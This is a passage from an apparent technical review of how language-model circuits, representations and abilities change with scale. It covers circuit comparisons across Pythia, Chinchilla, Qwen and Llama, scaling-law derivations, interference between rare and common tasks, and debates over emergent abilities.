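Some details differed between models. The 160-million-parameter model relied on induction heads to detect the repeated name, while the larger ones also used heads that attend directly to its earlier occurrence. GPT-2 has heads that lower the score of names they attend to, which works against the right answer. In Pythia, similar heads help by lowering the score of the repeated name. This gives Pythia a second way to rule out John, so its algorithm matches GPT-2's only in general outline.

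Larger models also didn't always learn the task sooner. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion had learning curves more like the 160-million-parameter model's.

### Why circuits grow

Circuits in larger models had more components. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.72 for the name and verb tasks, 0.9 for the year task and 0.6 for the pronoun task. Larger models' circuits also tended to keep the same components for longer during training.

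Some of this growth probably comes from larger models having more heads. Pythia-160M has 144 attention heads and Pythia-1.4B has 384, so a circuit in the larger model can spread the same step over more heads without adding a new step.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports this explanation. In its comparison of five models, model size accounted for 92.3% of the variation in measures of how circuits function. But the Pythia models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters behaved similarly, and they have a similar number of possible connections between components (about 11,000 and 10,000). According to the paper, five models are too few to separate the effect of parameter count from the effects of layout, baseline performance or redundancy.

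### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

The largest model in this literature with a comparable published circuit study is Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023) studied how Chinchilla converts the correct answer to a multiple-choice question into its letter, A, B, C or D.

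Forty-five components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, account for 80% of the direct contribution to predicting the correct letter. Copying only these components' activations from a prompt with a different correct answer recovered most of the model's performance on that answer. In one important group, each head attends from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copies it, much as a name mover copies a name. Earlier heads collect information about the content of the correct answer and help direct this attention.

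The researchers found three numbers were enough to describe how these heads match the end of the prompt to a letter. They suspected that the numbers represented an item's position in the list. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the three-number description recovered only a third to a half of the loss. So the heads seem to combine a general representation of list position with something specific to the usual letters.

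This study shows that the methods can work on a model 25 times as large as the largest one in which Tigges and colleagues traced circuits. It can't confirm that a circuit stays the same as models grow, because the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla has no working circuit for the task to compare. On a standard set of multiple-choice questions, that version picked the right letter 26% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 68% for the larger model.

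### How many heads it takes to break a circuit

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention layers affects circuits more than size does. In Pythia, each head computes its own queries, keys and values (the information it copies). In the Qwen2.5 models, groups of six or seven heads have separate queries but share keys and values. Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to cause 80% damage:

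| Model | Name task | Repeated random tokens | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The factual-recall column uses questions that all the models in a family could answer. The paper is inconsistent about this column's entry for the smallest Qwen model, giving it as eight removals in the text.

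These counts don't measure circuit size. If ten components must act in sequence, removing any one breaks the circuit, but a working copy needs all ten. If two components can each do the same job, removing one may do no damage. Venkatesh's results therefore don't contradict the finding that larger Pythia models have larger circuits.

They also don't show that the Qwen models use a simpler algorithm, because removing one set of shared values disables every head in its group, which by itself makes the counts smaller. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both the name task and factual recall was in the first layer. A first-layer head runs before other heads have recorded which name is repeated, so it can't use that record and probably supplies something that many later steps depend on.

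Other parts of the comparison are also uncertain. Most of the models gave the right name only slightly better odds than the wrong one, from 1.3 to 1 up to 3.9 to 1. The test found no working induction circuit in the smallest Pythia model, although Tigges and colleagues had found induction heads at work in its name circuit. As Venkatesh acknowledges, Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in their training data and methods as well as in their attention layers. Isolating the effect of shared keys and values would require two models that differ only in that respect.

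### Number comparison in three families

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compared model families on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" The researchers tested four Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all of which answered at least 98% of the questions correctly.

In the Qwen models, one or two heads in a middle or late layer appeared to write the answer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the activations entering layer 24 did not clearly separate "yes" from "no" along their two directions of greatest variation, but the outputs of two heads in that layer did. Pushing those outputs along the separating direction also shifted the model's answer. The pattern was similar across the Qwen models, though the layer and the number of heads differed.

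In Llama, the activations separated "yes" from "no" by layer 13, before the most influential head acted in layer 15. In Gemma, the separation began around layer 18, before the most influential head acted in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models spread the comparison over more components.

The difference in timing is clearer than the difference in spread. In Llama, the most influential head scored 0.23 and the next scored 0.09, compared with 0.22 and 0.13 for the top two heads in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama's circuit is therefore no less concentrated by this measure. The researchers traced connections between heads only in the Qwen models, and they acknowledge that Llama and Gemma may contain circuits their methods missed. Those two models were also the largest in the study, so size could explain part of what looks like a difference between families.

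### Representations shared between models

Many more studies compare models' representations than their circuits, because representations are easier to compare at scale. A common method is to give two models the same inputs and measure, within each model, how far apart the activations for different inputs are. If "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "car" in both models, and most other distances are also similar, the models have similar representations, even if no individual neuron in one matches a neuron in the other.

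In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations converge as the networks grow and train on more varied tasks, even between models of text and models of images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, and suggested that it happens because all the networks are learning about the same world.

Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku used some of the same internal features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and that it shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. This suggests that the larger model reuses more of its computation across languages, although a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish a trend.

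Newer work gives mixed support for convergence with size. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports that models share a geometry of predictions, and that larger Pythia models give completions closer to people's. The paper links this geometry to the statistics of language, which any good predictor has to learn. Models could therefore share it even if they compute their predictions differently.

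Other measures depend more on model family than on size. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens fit a branching tree. Parameter count alone was a weak predictor, and the combination of model family, type of text and layer mattered more. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), among models with similarly developed representations of emotion, two Llama models of different sizes had representations more similar to each other than to those of any model from another family. That is only one pair, but if size were the main influence, we would see the opposite.

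### Similar representations, different algorithms

The Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on circles but add them differently, so networks with similar representations may still use different algorithms. Likewise, two language models could represent "Mary" and "John" in the same way while one suppresses a name and the other a position. Inserting the message from the reordered sentence would distinguish them.

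The distance between activations can also be a poor guide to what affects a prediction. Xu first reported in May 2026, in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, that size affects how models arrange their activations. During training, models with vectors of up to 1,024 numbers gradually lost the match between distances in their late layers and the directions used for prediction, even as their loss improved, whereas models with vectors of 2,048 or more kept it. Removing a few dominant directions restored the match in the smaller models, so those directions seem to have been hiding it.

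*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026), a rewritten version of the same paper, drops the claim about size from its main text. It instead examines whether small changes in the output scores have small effects on the prediction. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a 50% chance each. Raising the score of "cup" by 1 and lowering that of "glass" by 1 changes the probabilities to 88% and 12%. Making the same changes to the scores of two very unlikely words hardly affects the prediction.

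Xu tested ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters by changing the final activations along the directions that move the output scores least. On average, these changes altered the prediction several times as much as random changes of the same length. The results varied widely, and in some models fewer than half of the texts showed a larger effect than random changes did. Xu studied only the final activations and did not test the usual similarity measures directly. Still, the result means two models' activations could be close in distance and favour different words.

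## Skills that only larger models learn

Comparing two models' circuits requires a task that both models can do. On some tasks, only the larger model succeeds. The smaller one may need more data, it may be unable to represent any solution, or training may use up its neurons on other tasks.

### How far extra data can take a small model

Developers plan training runs with the scaling formula that Finzi and colleagues also used. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted their final losses with

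L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants, including the irreducible loss L₀. The second term is the additional loss a model of size N would have even with unlimited data, and the third is the additional loss from training on only D tokens.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed compute budget fixes the product ND. Suppose we raise N by 1% and cut D by 1%. The size term falls by about α% and the data term rises by about β%. At the best split the two changes cancel:

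αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The data term is then α/β times the size term, so the excess loss (the loss above L₀) is

(1 + α/β) A/N^α

A smaller model with n parameters and unlimited data has an excess loss of A/n^α. It can catch up with the larger one only if

N/n < (1 + α/β)^(1/α)

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give α as 0.46 and β as 0.51, which makes the right-hand side about 4. On those numbers, a model given unlimited data can catch up with one up to about four times its size, but no larger.

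The two exponents seem to be a mix-up, though. In the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.46 and 0.51 describe how fast the best model size and amount of data grow with compute. Their exponents for the loss were 0.339 and 0.285, which give a factor of about 10. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit has exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which give a factor of about 7. With these values, a model half the size needs 2.5 times as much data to catch up, one a quarter the size needs 18 times as much, and one a sixth the size needs about 700 times.

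Huang and colleagues argue for the same kind of limit from two different exponents. They say that the excess loss falls as N^−0.34 when models train on the best split of compute, and as N^−0.46 when data are unlimited. This contradicts the derivation above, in which both losses fall as N^−α and differ only by the constant factor 1 + α/β. If the exponents did differ, the catch-up factor would grow without limit as models got larger, which would weaken their case. Their conclusion still holds, because more data never reduces the size term. They present the argument only as motivation for their experiments, and note that power laws may not hold in the limit.

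The formula is also least reliable for small models trained on enormous amounts of data. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that its errors are largest when model size and data are most out of balance. They raise the sum of the last two terms to a power k, which was between 0.31 and 0.45 in their main fits. The power cancels when we compare the two models, so the expression for the catch-up factor stays the same, but the fitted exponents change. On their two main sets of training runs, the new exponents imply factors of about 6.5 and 3, compared with 16 and 9 for the original formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the original formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the predicted ones grows. So there is probably a limit to how much extra data can help, but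 its size is uncertain.

The formula describes the average loss over all text. It doesn't say which skills account for the part that the smaller model can't reach.

### Common tasks take the neurons first

To find out, Huang and colleagues trained small networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks. Each task depends on its own set of features, some stronger than others. All tasks share one layer of N neurons, which can preserve N features in total. The lowest average error comes from keeping the N features with the highest utility, defined as

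utility = task frequency × feature strength

Suppose there are two tasks, with frequencies of 0.92 and 0.08, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The ranking begins:

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.920 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.230 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.102 |
| 4 | Rare task, first | 0.080 |
| 5 | Common task, fourth | 0.058 |
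| 6 | Rare task, second | 0.020 |

A network of width three uses all its neurons for the common task, capturing 96% of that task's total strength and none of the rare task. A fourth neuron goes to the rare task and captures 70% of it. A network of width three could have learned most of the rare task if it had trained on that task alone, so competition between the tasks in the mixture holds it back.

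Complex tasks are also at a disadvantage, because their strength is spread over many features, each with low utility. Frequency alone therefore doesn't determine the order of learning. When Huang and colleagues also varied complexity, some features of rarer tasks took priority over the weaker features of more common ones, as the ranking predicts.

The trained networks followed the ranking closely. In the simplest version, with one feature per task, a network of width N learned almost exactly the N most frequent tasks. Training it ten times longer, for a million steps, didn't improve performance on the tasks it hadn't learned.

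### Why narrow networks forget rare tasks

The ranking gives the best solution for each width, but the network still has to learn that solution from examples that may appear far apart during training. In one of these experiments, the rarest task made up only 0.25% of the data.

A rare example pushes a network of any width towards the rare feature. In a network of width three, the rare feature has to displace the third common feature, which has a utility of 0.102, compared with 0.080 for the rare feature. The common examples that follow reverse the change. In a network of width four, the weakest common feature has a utility of only 0.058, so the rare feature can displace it and stay.

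A neuron shared by two tasks can quickly forget the rarer one. Huang and colleagues show that, for a single such neuron, each update on the common task multiplies a small amount of rare-task learning by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, 82% of that learning is left after 10 common-task updates and 13% after 100. If the rare task appears only once every few hundred updates, the neuron loses almost all of that learning before the task appears again.

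Extra width also weakens the gradient from common tasks. That gradient can be no larger than a constant times the square root of how much of those tasks the network has yet to learn. If the amount left to learn falls to a hundredth, the limit on the gradient falls to a tenth. Once a wide network has nearly finished learning the common tasks, their gradient therefore disturbs the rare ones much less.

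They tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then inserting enough examples in one batch to keep its overall frequency the same. Longer gaps reduced what the networks knew of the rare task at the end of training, much more steeply in narrow networks. The ranking alone would not predict this, because utility was the same for every gap. With the longest gap, narrow networks learned a little from each insertion and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wider ones kept enough to build on. This is good evidence that forgetting matters in addition to the limit on how many features fit.

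### Injected tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models from the open OLMo family in five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models differ mainly in width, although the smallest also has half as many layers as the others.

Counting how often a natural task occurs in such text is difficult, so they added artificial tasks. They chose 100 random words and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model sees two of these words and must predict a third that indicates whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the addition task, it must predict the word for the sum modulo 100. Each task has 10,000 possible word pairs, half used for training and half for testing. The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency,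 even the longest runs included only about 5,000 examples.

Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better, on both training and unseen pairs. On addition, only the larger models showed grokking, and only at the higher frequencies. At 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the comparison task when their loss on ordinary text was the same, though larger models needed less data to get there. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, even as their loss on ordinary text kept falling. This is the clearest sign that the smaller models weren't just learning the same things more slowly.

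The comparison task depends on a single direction in the models' activations that puts the 100 words in numerical order. When the researchers replaced one word's position along this direction with another's, the answer changed as predicted in 96% of cases. For addition, they counted the frequencies of the Fourier waves that networks use for modular sums. Larger models and models trained on the tasks more often developed these features sooner and more fully. The frequency count is a rough measure, since McCracken and colleagues found that some larger networks add correctly with fewer frequencies.

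The gradient measurements are harder to interpret. For the comparison task, Huang and colleagues took the neurons in the first MLP layer with the largest gradients and calculated which change to their weights would most improve performance on the task. They compared this with the change each batch produced, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In batches that contained the task, the similarity was about 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter one. For ordinary text alone, it was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with swings of about 0.09, and averaged almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model, with swings of about 0.02.

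A positive similarity would help the task, so the damage in the small model must come from the swings. Random directions are also closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions, so some of this difference would appear between any two unrelated tasks. That is compatible with the idea that width reduces interference. But the researchers did not test whether removing the interference from a small model would let it learn the task, so the causal evidence is stronger in the toy networks than in the language models.

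They also acknowledge that they did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained for much longer than usual, and that other task frequencies might give different results. They consider their explanation compatible with others, such as limits on what a small network can represent. The experiments fairly directly support their suggestion that developers could sometimes add examples of a rare task instead of enlarging the model, at least for tasks developers can identify in advance.

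### Skills as separate units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a similar ranking in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why the loss follows a power law. They suppose that text prediction depends on many separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the k-th quantum is used with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), a model that has learned the first n has an excess loss roughly proportional to n^−α.

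If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, the number of quanta learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. Learning a quantum also requires a minimum number of examples of it, and later quanta are rarer. When data is the limit, n therefore grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the amount of training data, and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.5, halving the excess loss takes four times the parameters or eight times the data.

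"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes a dataset of 500 parity problems, on which models should learn separate skills at different scales. Each problem was to find the parity of three bits at its own hidden positions in a 100-bit string, and some problems occurred much more often than others. The average loss fell smoothly with the number of parameters and the amount of data, roughly as a power law. But the loss on each problem stayed high up to a certain scale and then dropped, which shows that a smooth curve can be the average of hundreds of sudden changes.

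Language models fit this picture less well. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute with such curves, because enough small steps can add up to any smooth decline. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar list of subtasks from a model of the data, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel.

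The theory also predicts that the data exponent in the scaling formula equals α/(α + 1), where α is the size exponent. With the size exponent of 0.339 from Hoffmann and colleagues, the prediction is 0.25, not far from their data exponent of 0.285. The corrected fit matches less well, with 0.26 predicted and 0.366 observed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise says that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps.

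Both this theory and the ranking by utility imply that a larger model learns what a smaller one does and then adds rarer skills. That would fit the finding that small and large Pythia models share the main steps of the name circuit. The theory of quanta assumes that a small model runs out of capacity, while the work on interference also describes how training favors other skills over the rare ones.

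### When features overlap

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains the power law by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and doesn't rely on a list of missing skills. When superposition is weak, the network represents only the most frequent features and keeps them apart, so the loss depends on how common the missing features are. When superposition is strong, the network represents every feature, but the features overlap and interfere with each other.

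In the strong case, the loss comes from the overlaps. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling a network's width halves this interference. The loss then falls in inverse proportion to width for many distributions of feature frequency. A transformer's parameter count, N, grows roughly as depth times the square of width. If depth and width grow in proportion, the loss should fall roughly as N^(−1/3), close to the exponent of 0.348 in the corrected fit.

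Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they examined, and report that the models quantitatively matched their predictions. If they are right, a small model may contain a blurred version of a feature that it should lack according to the utility ranking. The toy networks in the interference experiments are closer to weak superposition, since each can preserve only as many features as it has neurons.

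Both accounts involve interference, but of different kinds. In the superposition account, features overlap, so one active feature disturbs the reading of another each time the network runs. In the account of Huang and colleagues, training on one task undoes what the network has learned about another. Both could happen in the same model. Even a network that clearly represents the 100 words of the addition task can't add them without the circuit that combines the waves. The superposition account may therefore explain the average loss well but explain little about why a small model never learns a particular algorithm.

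### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper concludes that extrapolating from the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, all-or-nothing scores such as exact match can jump while the probability of each correct token improves smoothly. Take an answer of ten tokens that counts as correct only if every token is right, and suppose that errors are independent:

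| Accuracy on each token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% is a large improvement, but it barely changes the exact-match score. Most of the rise in that score comes after per-token accuracy passes 80%, so a researcher who saw only the exact-match scores might think the ability had appeared suddenly.

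This shows that a score can jump without a sudden change in the model. A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. In the parity experiments, the average loss fell smoothly while the loss on separate problems dropped suddenly, even though loss is a continuous measure.

Some jumps also remain when researchers change the score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained on addition from different random seeds and tests them on sums of unfamiliar length. It uses a continuous score, each model's highest loss on any token of the answer, but the results still fall into separate clusters. A study with a single run at each size may therefore report a sudden jump even if the chance of success rises gradually, for example from two runs in ten at one size to eight in ten at the next.

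Other jumps follow from the architecture. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, and argues that this counts against the claim that emergence is a mirage. The task is a fair counterexample, as is the induction head, which ordinarily needs two layers. But these thresholds depend on depth, so adding the same number of parameters as extra width wouldn't cross them.

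*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, tracked models' performance during training on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. Performance began to rise only when the loss on ordinary text fell below a certain value. The same turning point appeared in accuracy, in the probability of the correct choice, and in the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. A model must both know the answer and connect it to the right letter, so even in the continuous scores, the turning point could partly reflect learning the multiple-choice format.

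Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by loss instead of size, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). Under this definition, an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Under the scaling formula, a small model could acquire such an ability by training on more data if the ability appears at a loss above L₀ + A/N^α, the lowest loss the model can reach. The injected tasks suggest that this works for common skills but not for very rare ones.
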